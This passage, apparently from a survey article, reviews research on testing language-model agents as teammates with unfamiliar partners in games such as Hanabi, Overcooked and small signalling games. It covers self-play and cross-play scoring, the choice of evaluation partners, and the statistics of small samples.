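# Testing language-model agents as teammates in multiplayer games

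## Cooperating with a partner one has never practised with

Since about 2023, researchers have placed large language models in multiplayer games as players with teammates. Many of these tests measure how well a model works with a partner whose habits it has had no chance to learn. The partner may be a different model, a program from another laboratory or a person. Games suit these tests because they can be scored and restarted from the same position, and because the experimenter can choose the partner. The question predates language models, and most of its vocabulary comes from earlier work on robots and on programs that learn a game by trial and error.

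### Agents, games and partners

A language model only produces text, so to play a game it needs software, called a harness, that describes the game to it and turns its replies into moves. The model and harness together are an LLM agent, which in some games can also send messages to teammates. Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Coordination*, built a typical agent from three parts. The first is a memory that holds the rules, a written description of the current situation and a list of the agent's earlier actions. The second is the model, which reads all of this and picks an action in ordinary words, such as fetching an onion from a particular dispenser. The third, which they call grounding, converts the phrase into the small steps that the game accepts and filters out actions that are impossible at that moment. This cycle then repeats, and it is the same when the model receives an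 image instead of a written description.

In a second design, the model writes a whole strategy as a computer program before play begins. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, call these "code agents" and call those that choose moves one at a time "text agents". Neither kind trains on the game, so both rely only on the prompt and what the model has already learned.

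In a cooperative game, all players on a team share one score. In a mixed-motive game, players gain from cooperating but also have conflicting interests, as when several boats fish the same lake and each crew wants the largest catch. Cooperative games are the cleaner test of teamwork because nobody has a reason to cheat. A poor result therefore points to weak play or poor coordination, whereas in a mixed-motive game it may come from greed or distrust.

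An agent's score also depends on who its teammates are. In self-play they are copies of the agent itself; in cross-play the experimenter pairs agents trained by different people, or at least in different training runs. The scores can differ enormously because of conventions, which are shared but arbitrary rules about what an action or signal means. Driving on the left, for example, works well until a driver crosses into a country that drives on the right. Copies share the conventions they learned in training, while strangers share only those that both happen to have learned elsewhere. When no shared convention applies, a player has to use theory of mind, which means reasoning about what another player knows, believes or intends. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) gives the example of a driver who comes up behind a row of stopped cars, cannot see the road in front of them,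 and concludes that a pedestrian must be crossing.

Ad hoc teamwork is one of two names for the problem of cooperating with an unfamiliar partner. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) used it in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, where they challenged their field to build an agent that could join teammates it knew nothing about and be useful to them. Their opening example is a cyclist who falls in a foreign park. Several passers-by run to help, but they may not share a language, and none of them knows who has a phone or first-aid training. Another example is a pick-up football match, where a good newcomer soon sees whether the others are stronger or weaker and finds a role to fit. Stone and colleagues proposed testing a candidate by removing a random member from a working team, putting the candidate in the empty place and recording the score. The candidate has to adjust to the remaining teammates.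 Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, still defined the field in much the same way, as collaboration with new teammates without prior coordination.

The other name is zero-shot coordination. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used it for a stricter situation, in which two agents with separate designers meet once, without joint practice or time to revise their strategies. Unlike ad hoc teamwork, their version also assumes that the partner has prepared for a stranger too. They asked what general training method independent designers should agree on if they cannot agree on anything about the particular game. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) therefore treats zero-shot coordination as a narrow kind of ad hoc teamwork. Many writers use the term more loosely. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*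 (2023) applies it to any meeting between an agent and a new partner, human or not, with the same interests, so it is worth checking in each study whether the agents could adapt during play.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues used a simple game to explain the difficulty of cooperating with an unfamiliar partner. Two strangers each pull one of the same ten unlabelled levers without communicating. They receive a reward if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. If every lever gives a reward of 1, the players can only choose at random, so they match one time in ten.

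If one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1, a player who wants the full payment has to pick among nine identical levers. A partner who does the same will match that pick with probability 1/9, so the expected payment is about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that two strangers can both single out. If both pull it, they collect 0.9 for certain, roughly eight times as much. Neither has a reason to switch, because they get nothing if they pull different levers.

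An agent that trains with a copy of itself never learns to choose the 0.9 lever, because the pair can get the maximum reward by always choosing the same lever worth 1. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the self-play agents did this and scored 1.0 in training, but they failed completely when paired with agents from other training runs.

Their remedy, other-play, changes the training partner. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the first player uses strategy π₁ and the second uses π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every renaming φ of the game's parts that leaves the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so one player's fourth lever may be the other's seventh. Agreeing on "the fourth lever" then no longer scores reliably, and the best strategy is for both players to choose the odd lever.

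Hu and colleagues deliberately left out of the puzzle the shared cues that people rely on all the time, to see what the structure of a game alone allows. In a real room, one lever would be red or nearest the door, and two strangers might well both choose it. Game theorists call such solutions focal points, and the standard example is where to look for a friend you have lost in New York. A language model, though, receives its game as text, which is full of shared cues.

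### Before language models

Programs trained largely through self-play had already beaten the best humans at chess, Go and poker when Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used two toy games to explain why the same method might not produce good teammates. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points even against the opponent's best reply. The human makes a mistake, and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the program chooses a move that would earn 8 points if its partner made the best move. The human makes a mistake, and both get 1. Unlike an opponent's mistake, a partner's mistake lowers the program's score, and the loss is larger if the program was not designed to allow for such mistakes.

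The same year, Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test of cooperation and released software so that others could run the same tests. In this card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few hints. The researchers set two challenges, which were to learn a good strategy in self-play and to play well in ad hoc teams after watching ten games among the future teammates. Learning agents that scored 20 or more out of 25 with copies of themselves scored far lower with other partners, and some scored almost nothing. Differences in their conventions explain much of the drop. One agent used colour hints to mean that its partner could discard the fourth card, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. None of these agents could learn from the ten sample games, so their scores reflect whether their conventions happened to match and don't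 measure their ability to adapt.

Bard and colleagues also gave zero points to any game in which the team ran out of lives, which penalizes mismatched pairs heavily. This rule does not account for the collapse in scores, which also occurred when Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points. In their tests, agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. Other-play raised the second average to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with an extra training task.

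They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a strong self-play bot. That self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents trained the same way but with different random seeds. A bot's score with such similar agents is evidently a poor guide to how well it will play with people.

Carroll and colleagues studied this question in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and serve it for 20 points, as often as they can in 400 time steps. The researchers recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, about 16 games for each, and trained two models to imitate human play, each on a separate half of the recordings. One model was a practice partner for a new agent, and the other, the human proxy, stood in for a person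 at test time. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but drastically worse with the proxy, where they struggled even to equal an agent that simply copied human moves. Later tables from Agashe and colleagues show that in the most cramped kitchen, self-play scored 198.8 points, or about ten soups, with its copy. With the proxy, the copying agent scored 104 to 110, and the agent that had practised with a human model scored 156 to 164.

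With real people the pattern was the same but weaker. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online, and each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with a human model beat the self-play types in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Overall, its lead was statistically significant (p = .01 over plain self-play, and p < .01 over a variant that trains a small population of agents together). These figures exclude 41 games that were broken or in which people made no real attempt to cook, often because they were blocking the agent to see how it would react. Including those games, the lead over plain self-play is not quite significant (p = .06). Carroll and colleagues suspected that the gap was smaller with real people because they learn an agent's quirks and work around them, which a fixed proxy cannot do.

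In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for a soup there while the human filled the bottom one. In another, it would go round the central counter in only one direction, and it kept bumping into the human until the human gave way. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a self-play agent as having learned to "collaborate with its identical twin".

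Clashing conventions now seem a less certain explanation for the failures in the kitchens than they did in 2019. Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that a stranger leads the agents into situations they never met in training, but thought it unlikely. The experiments in *OvercookedV2* (2025) make it more plausible. In two of the same kitchens, self-play agents that scored around 200 with themselves often delivered almost nothing with each other. When training also included situations that an unfamiliar partner might create, no pairing failed. The experiments paired agents with each other, not with people, but they suggest that much of the failure came from narrow training, and that these kitchens require partners to share fewer conventions than Hanabi does.

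Later training methods address that narrowness. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, described self-play agents as overfitted to their training partners, and much of the work since then has trained agents with more varied partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) continues this work with a study in which 73 recruited participants cooked with the agents, and it still includes self-play among its baselines.

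### What language models changed

An LLM agent can play a game after reading the rules. It hasn't trained over millions of games with a copy of itself, so it has had no occasion to develop the private codes that made the Hanabi agents play badly with unfamiliar partners. Agashe and colleagues saw this difference when they tested GPT-4-turbo, a model from early 2024, in Hanabi. It averaged 13.66 points with a copy of itself and 15.00 with an unfamiliar trained agent, while a self-play agent dropped from 23.66 to 11.33. Each average comes from three games, so GPT-4-turbo's small rise means little. It is more interesting that its score didn't drop sharply, though it also started from a much lower score than the self-play agent.

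Human writing also gives language models a great deal of knowledge about people, such as which side of the road a country drives on, how card players hint to one another, and that a big red arrow means "this one". In principle, this gives two agents that have never played together a large stock of focal points, including many that a person would share. An agent that learns only from game scores has no access to them.

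Language-model agents can also talk to their partners. Earlier research on ad hoc teams studied communication with unknown teammates through a limited set of symbols. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) lets agents use ordinary language, with no protocol fixed in advance, and aims to test whether language models have acquired ad hoc teamwork without being trained for it. Players who can talk can simply agree on which lever to pull. Many tests therefore restrict or forbid messages, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether an agent can interpret its partner's actions.

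Hayler and colleagues tested agents built on models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in nine small cooperative games. The agents often failed to coordinate, even though they were told that the aim was to do well with an independently built partner. In a typical failure, one model picked an arbitrary signal and justified it as the natural choice, while its partner treated the opposite meaning as equally natural. Even copies of the same model sometimes disagreed, because they share their training but reason separately during play. Self-play is therefore a weaker guarantee of common habits for LLM agents than it was for the trained agents of 2019. Neither more capable models nor longer reasoning before each move reliably improved results.

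## How a teamwork evaluation is designed and scored

An agent may do badly with an unfamiliar partner because it is poor at teamwork, or because it misread the map, answered too slowly, or lacked the skill to win the game even alone. The test's design determines which of these explanations a reader can rule out.

Most cooperative tests share a formal model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every player gets its own observation, which may leave out much of the game's state, and chooses an action based on what it has seen and done so far. The players' actions, along with some chance, determine the next state and a single reward that all players share. The game is hard because each player has to act without knowing everything its partner knows. In a mixed-motive game, players still have separate observations, but each gets its own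 reward.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

The seats in a game often demand different skills. One player may give hints while the other interprets them, so two agents can do well one way round and badly the other. Hayler and colleagues therefore define the cross-play score of two agents as the average over both seatings:

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A, B) + J(B, A)]

Here J(A, B) is the average team score with A in the first seat and B in the second. Take two invented models with these scores out of 20:

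| | A in second seat | B in second seat |
|---|---|---|
| **A in first seat** | 18 | 6 |
| **B in first seat** | 10 | 14 |

The self-play scores lie on the diagonal and average (18 + 14)/2 = 16. The cross-play score is (6 + 10)/2 = 8, so the gap is 8 points. An experimenter who always put A first would have reported a cross-play score of 6 and a gap of 10. Order also matters for real pairs. In the maze experiments of *The Collaboration Gap*, the result depended heavily on which model opened the conversation.

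A small gap can also mislead. Two agents that score 2 with every partner have no gap, so the gap means little without the scores.

For agents that write their strategy as a program, Hayler and colleagues add a case between self-play and cross-play. They ask the same model for two programs independently and pair them. They found a clear loss, which cannot come from differences between models.

### Who sits in the other seat

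A copy of the model being tested is the easiest partner to provide but the least informative. If all the players follow the same fixed habit and it suits the game, they look just like players that adapt to each other. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes habit from adaptation with a mixed-motive game. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their savings with a probability that the experimenters set. Splitting the target equally means contributing 2 per round. When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models contributed roughly that amount at every risk above zero, which looks like sensible cooperation. But four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and the money helped nobody.

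Huynh and colleagues then seated one model beside five scripted players. When the scripted players never pay, the model cannot reach the target alone, and when they always pay 4, they reach it without the model's help. In both cases the model earns most by paying nothing, but no model did so. Because the scripts were fixed, the researchers could check every sequence of ten moves and find the best reply exactly.

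Scripted players behave oddly. In *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), human reviewers judged only 13 of 30 episodes with fully scripted opponents realistic. When a script made the crucial move and a language model handled everything else, they judged 29 of 30 realistic. However, adding the language model makes it impossible to compute the best reply to that player.

Trained agents are another option, inexpensive and repeatable, but they often resemble the partners that the tested agent met in its own training. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters by ranking five training methods for *Overcooked* agents with several kinds of partner. In one kitchen, the ranking with self-play partners was almost unrelated to the ranking with human partners (a rank correlation of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). The method that came first with self-play partners came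 fourth with people. The ranking with human proxies was closer to the human one, with a correlation of 0.60. In another kitchen, the correlations were 0.70 for self-play partners and 0.90 for human proxies. A ranking of five methods is coarse, but the choice of partner can evidently change which agent looks best.

### Partners held back for the test

Machine-learning researchers normally test a system on examples that it never saw in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) applies this rule to the other players in a game, testing agents with players they never met in training. It calls the map and its rules the substrate and the unfamiliar players the background population. Together, these make a test scenario. Developers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents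 meet the background population only in the test.

Leibo and colleagues explain their set-up with the example of a self-driving car maker that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Visitor mode puts the tested agents in the minority to see whether they can pick up the local conventions. In resident mode they are the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. Another mode uses copies of one agent for every player, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

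The main score is the tested agents' average reward. It doesn't measure harm to the background players, so the designers suggest recording those players' reward as well. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, extended the protocol to language models in a 2024 contest. Entrants practised on public scenarios, the organisers ranked their agents on hidden ones, and the top five then played each other.

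Wang and colleagues train the hidden partners by adding bonuses or penalties for particular events to the ordinary game reward, which gives each partner its own preferences without making it sabotage the team. For every partner they also train a best response, an agent that learns to play with that partner alone. They then choose test partners whose best responses differ, because a partner that behaves differently from another but calls for the same best response adds little to the test. They also include earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

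The evaluation also uses the best responses to score the agent, dividing its points with each partner by the points that partner's best response earns. Suppose an agent earns 150 points with a partner whose best response earns 200, and 36 with a clumsy partner whose best response earns 40. Its scores are 0.75 and 0.90, so it did better with the clumsy partner relative to what was possible, despite earning fewer points. Wang and colleagues average these ratios over the middle half of the results. By this measure, the methods they tested did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones. The evaluation's weak point is the list of events, which a person has to write and which may miss habits that real partners have.

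### Messages, clocks and harnesses

When players can talk freely, they also have to agree on what their words mean. In one exchange from *The Collaboration Gap*, two copies of Grok 3 discussed a maze in coordinates, but one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. A designer can prevent this failure by fixing the message format, but then can't see whether the agents can repair it. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) forbids messages and tells each copy that its partner is the same model. The copies may succeed by reasoning about their partner, but also because they share a habit.

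Designers also choose whether the game waits for the model's answer. In turn-based mode, a model can think for a minute without penalty. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) compares the same tasks paused, live and sped up. In live play the last command stays active, so Mario may keep running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) includes *Overcooked* among its real-time games, where a slow answer can also hold up a partner. Scores from paused games are therefore weak evidence of how well a model plays with a person in real time.

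The harness, which is the software around the model, can have a surprisingly large effect on scores. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a harness moved scores away from the level of random play and made them steadier. This helps designers rank models, which are impossible to tell apart when they all play almost at random. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) tests the parts of a harness separately. Help with perception mattered most in spatial puzzles such as *Sokoban*, and memory mattered most in longer games. A score therefore measures the model and harness together. Smith and colleagues separated the two by letting contestants submit only the harness, so that nobody could win by paying for a stronger model.

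Hayler and colleagues have a different objection to elaborate harnesses in tests with unfamiliar partners, which is that independent developers are unlikely to use the same one. If both players run the same specialised software, part of the coordination has happened before the game starts.

A single sentence in the prompt can change the results. When Huynh and colleagues told their models that only their own final payoff counted, most contributed less to the pool when the risk was zero. More neutral wording without that sentence did not have this effect.

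### Separating teamwork from individual skill

*The Collaboration Gap* makes an unusually clear comparison of three conditions. In the first, one model solves a maze with the whole map. In the second, it gets two half-maps that together show everything. In the third, two copies of the model get one half each and have to agree on every move. The drop in performance from the first condition to the second measures the difficulty of combining the halves, and any further drop in the third comes from having a partner. Of the 32 models tested, about half solved the mazes almost perfectly with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with two halves. Virtually all did worse when paired with a copy, so an inability to solve mazes cannot explain most of the loss.

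In games with several characters, letting one agent play every role can provide an upper limit on team performance. In principle, a single controller that sees everything can do at least as well as separate players, because it could always imitate them. In *ROAR* (2026), a test built on action-shooter games, central control improved cooperation in turn-based play. Its advantage shrank in real time, and in the 40-millisecond condition it was sometimes worse than separate control, probably because one model had to read every player's observations and write every player's actions while the game kept running. A single controller is therefore not a reliable upper limit in real-time play.

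Two other comparisons change the information players receive. Removing messages shows how much the team gains from talking. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), this caused the largest fall in coordination for both models tested, larger than removing memory or reasoning. If the score had stayed the same, the game might not have required talking, or the agents might not have used each other's messages. The other comparison shows every player the full state while they still act separately. If the team still fails, it must have trouble dividing the work or timing its actions, since nobody lacks information.

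Testing a human team under the same restrictions shows what score is achievable. Without that comparison, a low score for the models may only mean that the hints are too sparse for anyone. The comparison is fair only if the people get the same view, the same message limits and a similar amount of practice. Two friends who always play together are a poor match for two models that haven't played together before.

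### What counts as success

A team's final score doesn't show where play went wrong, so *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures three abilities of models that play from images: recognising what is on the screen, predicting another player's next action, and earning points. It scales points so that random play scores 0 and an ideal player scores 100. Across ten games, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, recognised 84.9% of the elements but predicted only 46.6% of the actions. The best overall result for points was 31.4. In *Overcooked*, o3's recognition fell to 69.8%, low enough to spoil some of its decisions there, although vision seems to be a minor problem on average.

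Other designers score the teamwork directly, but *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows that a team can rate highly on coordination and still do badly at the task. A language model read the agents' messages and plans and rated their coordination. In a *Minecraft* building task, Llama 3.1 70B received the highest coordination score of five models, 75 out of 100, but its task score was 0.21. GPT-4o mini received 61.5 for coordination and 33.6 for the task. Agents can evidently write orderly plans and build almost nothing. *CollabBench* (2026) also criticises final scores, because they ignore the social qualities that matter to a human partner.

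Even when a language-model judge agrees closely with human raters, its scores can lead to false conclusions about teamwork. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". For example, a judge may slightly favour longer messages. Thousands of additional scores shrink the error bars but don't remove this bias, so a difference in message length can eventually appear as a significant difference in teamwork.

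Arawjo's remedy is to have people rate a sample of the same games, use their ratings to estimate the judge's error, and correct the judge's scores for the full set. In the simplest version, the corrected average is the judge's average over all games plus the average of (human score − judge score) over the sample. The correction widens the error bars because the sample is small.

A safer use of a language model is to convert free text into a form a program can check. *The Collaboration Gap* uses GPT-4.1 to extract the agreed route from the conversation, then uses ordinary code to compare it with the maze.

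### Familiar games and generated ones

Training data for language models covers many popular games, so a good score may come from memory. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested this by disguising noughts and crosses. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit on a three-by-three grid where every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Most models played about as well as in the original. The original game's name also appeared in many models' reasoning, so a disguise does not fully prevent recall.

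Disguising a coordination game by rewording it also changes the task, because two strangers can use the words to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals in one game from "light on" and "light off" to a red and a blue light. GPT models then chose the safe option more often, although the payoffs were identical.

New games avoid some of this trouble, and software can now generate them. Gu and colleagues' system, Fig, takes a description of a behaviour, such as cooperation or betrayal, selects suitable games from a catalogue of 135 and invents others. It then changes the rules, the opponents or the tested player's instructions to make the behaviour worthwhile. A coding agent builds each version and writes automatic checks of the game record, and a language-model judge looks for behaviour that the checks cannot detect.

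Many test ideas never become working tests. For six behaviours, 177 of 436 pairings of a behaviour with a catalogue game produced a working test, as did 27 of 60 invented games. Human reviewers considered 54 of 60 generated scenarios good tests of the behaviour they targeted. On those games, the judge agreed with people in 48 of 54 cases (89%), while two people agreed with each other in 23 of 29 (79%).

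Five models tried to cooperate in 79.6% of the valid episodes of the cooperation tests. In games with an unaltered control, the rate was 14.7 percentage points higher with the alterations, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 35.1, so the true effect could be zero. Reviewers also saw models misunderstand the new rules. In one game, a model mistook the number of players in a grid space for a payoff, concluded that an ally had betrayed it, and planned its later moves accordingly. Unfamiliar rules make models less likely to rely on recall but more likely to make this kind of error. Fig also has little coverage of games in which all players share one goal and see the same information.

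### How many games are enough

Games between language models are slow and expensive, and many published scores rest on ten games or fewer. Suppose an agent fails in ten independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all ten fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this result, set that probability to 5%:

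(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

An agent that wins about a quarter of its games has about a one in twenty chance of losing ten in a row. Ten losses with no wins therefore give a 95% one-sided upper bound of about 26% on the agent's win rate. Bringing that bound below 5% would take 59 losses in a row.

The most common formula for error bars does not show this uncertainty when every game has the same outcome. The formula is 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of games, so the result is zero whenever p̂ is 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small samples. Rada and Lisý used the Wilson interval when GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each failed to win any of ten games of Connect Four against a search program. The interval runs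 from 0 to 28%, and its upper limit is slightly higher than the bound above because the interval is two-sided.

Comparing two agents takes even more games. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), one version of an agent won 3 of 10 games and another won 6 of 10. A standard test of that difference gives p ≈ 0.37, so chance could easily account for it.

These calculations all assume that attempts are independent. Ten runs from the same starting position may repeat one mistake ten times, and players in the same game share its history. Huynh and colleagues therefore count each game once, however many players it has. Cross-play makes the shortage of games worse. Ten agents form 45 pairs, each with two possible seatings, so ten games per seating requires 900 games and still leaves a wide interval around every entry in the table. An agent's average over all its partners is much more precise than any single entry,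 so results for the best or worst pair should be read cautiously.

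## Small games that isolate one coordination problem

Long games test many skills at once, and even careful comparisons only partly separate them. Another approach is to shrink the game until only one difficulty remains. If a model fails at a game with two moves and half a page of rules, it probably hasn't misread a map or forgotten an earlier turn. Hayler and colleagues designed their nine cooperative games this way. Some make a player choose between a risky signal and a safe option. Others require two players in identical positions to take different roles, or to settle on the same choice among several equal ones.

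### Cat and Dog

The game they studied most closely has two players, Alice and Bob, on opposite sides of a wall. Only Alice can see whether the animal on her side is a cat or a dog. She moves once, and then Bob moves once unless her move ended the game.

| Player | Move | Change in the shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game | +1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
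| Alice | Turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Guess the animal correctly | +10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | +0.5 |

Removing the wall deducts 5 points but lets Bob see the animal and collect 10, so the team is certain to finish with 5. Using the light deducts nothing and could earn the full 10, but only if both players give it the same meaning. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, and nothing in the rules favours either.

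Suppose that Bob always guesses, and that he reads Alice's signal correctly with probability q. The signal is then worth, on average,

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

This exceeds the safe 5 points only when q is above 0.75. A stranger is equally likely to hold either convention, so q is 0.5 and the signal earns 0 points on average if Bob guesses, less than the 1 point for ending the game. If Bob declines to guess, the signal earns 0.5. With an unfamiliar partner, Alice should remove the wall, and Bob should decline to guess if he sees only a light.

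Two copies of one model need a strong shared habit before signalling makes sense. If each copy independently picks "on means cat" with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². This exceeds 0.75 only when a is above about 0.85, or below about 0.15 if the habit runs the other way.

In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro was Alice and GPT-5.2 was Bob. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning of the light, and that the guaranteed 5 points were very safe. It then argued that acting usually goes with the first option, so a lit bulb should mean "cat", and that a rational partner would try for the 10, so it turned on the light. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a lit bulb is an active warning and so naturally means "dog". It guessed dog without considering whether to decline to guess, and the team lost 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro should have taken the 5 points for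 the reasons it first gave, but it was too confident about what its partner would find natural.

### How the models played it

When Hayler and colleagues paired different models, the average scores were well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on means cat", which worked with a copy of itself but worked badly with other models. Over 100 rounds with copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 points and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, so it would have done better by ending every game immediately.

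Besides having clashing conventions, some models sent signals that carried no information. Hayler and colleagues also prompted each model 100 times from the same position to see how often it chose each move. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so no partner could have inferred the animal from the light.

Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best policy for both seats. As Alice they usually removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess when they saw only a light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did far worse, though it has roughly seventy times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B. The small models made markedly worse choices with reasoning switched off.

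The researchers then told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself. This could justify signalling if the model had a consistent habit, but the models had none. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%. Otherwise, it now turned on the light for both cats and dogs, so a copy could only guess. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall in over 95% of cases before they were told about their partner, and afterwards in about half of the cases where the animal was a dog. The models behaved as if they could count on a shared habit, without checking what they themselves would do in their partner's role.

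More reasoning has no consistent effect. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 points at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to imagine a convention that its partner would share. Hayler and colleagues report a decline for Grok 4.1 Fast as well, but its three averages (1.20, −0.75 and 0.41) each have a standard error of about 1 and show no clear trend. Three newer models removed the wall more often with more effort, though by very different amounts:

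| Share of cases in which Alice removed the wall | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is later and generally stronger than GPT-5.2, yet it chose the safe move much less often. Google's models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro's predecessor had always signalled, but in a later set of pairings Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice, with four different partners. It scored exactly 5 in every game, which is possible only by removing the wall. The twelve pairings of different models in that set, each played five times, still averaged only 2.9 points.

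A separate experiment also found no benefit from longer reasoning. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the same answer as an unseen partner. They varied the reasoning effort of two open OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list.

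### Programs written in advance

Five models also acted as code agents and wrote a program for each of the nine games. The averages below show how well each program did when paired with itself, with a second program from the same model, and with programs from other models.

| Game | Own other half | Second program, same model | Other models | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
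| Ten-round version | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, altered | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

In every game except the altered Tiny Hanabi, programs from different models scored less than they would have by playing safe. Models also differed in how well their own programs matched each other. In Cat and Dog, separate programs from Gemini 3 Pro always matched and scored 10, while those from Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.50.

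Another game, Narrow Tunnel, tests whether two players in mirror-image positions can take different roles. They start at opposite ends of a tunnel, and each has to reach the other end through a middle tile that holds only one player. Hayler and colleagues modelled it on a video of two driverless Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage as each tried to give way. Claude Opus 4.5's program makes the player heading right wait, while GPT-5.2's gives that player priority. Either rule works if both players follow it. When the two programs play each other, both wait if Claude's is heading right. If Claude's is heading left, both try to enter the middle tile and neither moves.

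Agents that choose each move as they play can avoid some of these deadlocks by watching their partner. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast got through the tunnel in all 50 games, and two copies of GPT-5.2 failed in only 2% of theirs. They also did well in the ten-round version of Cat and Dog, which replaces the animals with coloured levers and the light with shapes. The safe strategy of always revealing the correct lever earns 50 points in total. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, so they usually established a working signal, though GPT-5.2 scored below 50 in 16% of games.

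These results favour playing move by move, but the comparison is rough. The move-by-move agents played most of the nine games only with copies of themselves, because prompting a model for every move is expensive.

### Names and word order

The names that a language model reads in a game's description can make coordination easier or harder.

Tiny Hanabi shows both effects. Each player receives card 1 or card 2, and the first player chooses A, B or C. The second player sees that choice before choosing. If both choose B, they score 8 whatever the cards, but they can score 10 if the first player's choice signals which card they hold. In the altered version, two signalling schemes are equally good, so a method that ignores the names of the choices can do no better than 8. The models' programs averaged 9.53 with each other because most of them used alphabetical order, with A for card 1 and C for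 card 2.

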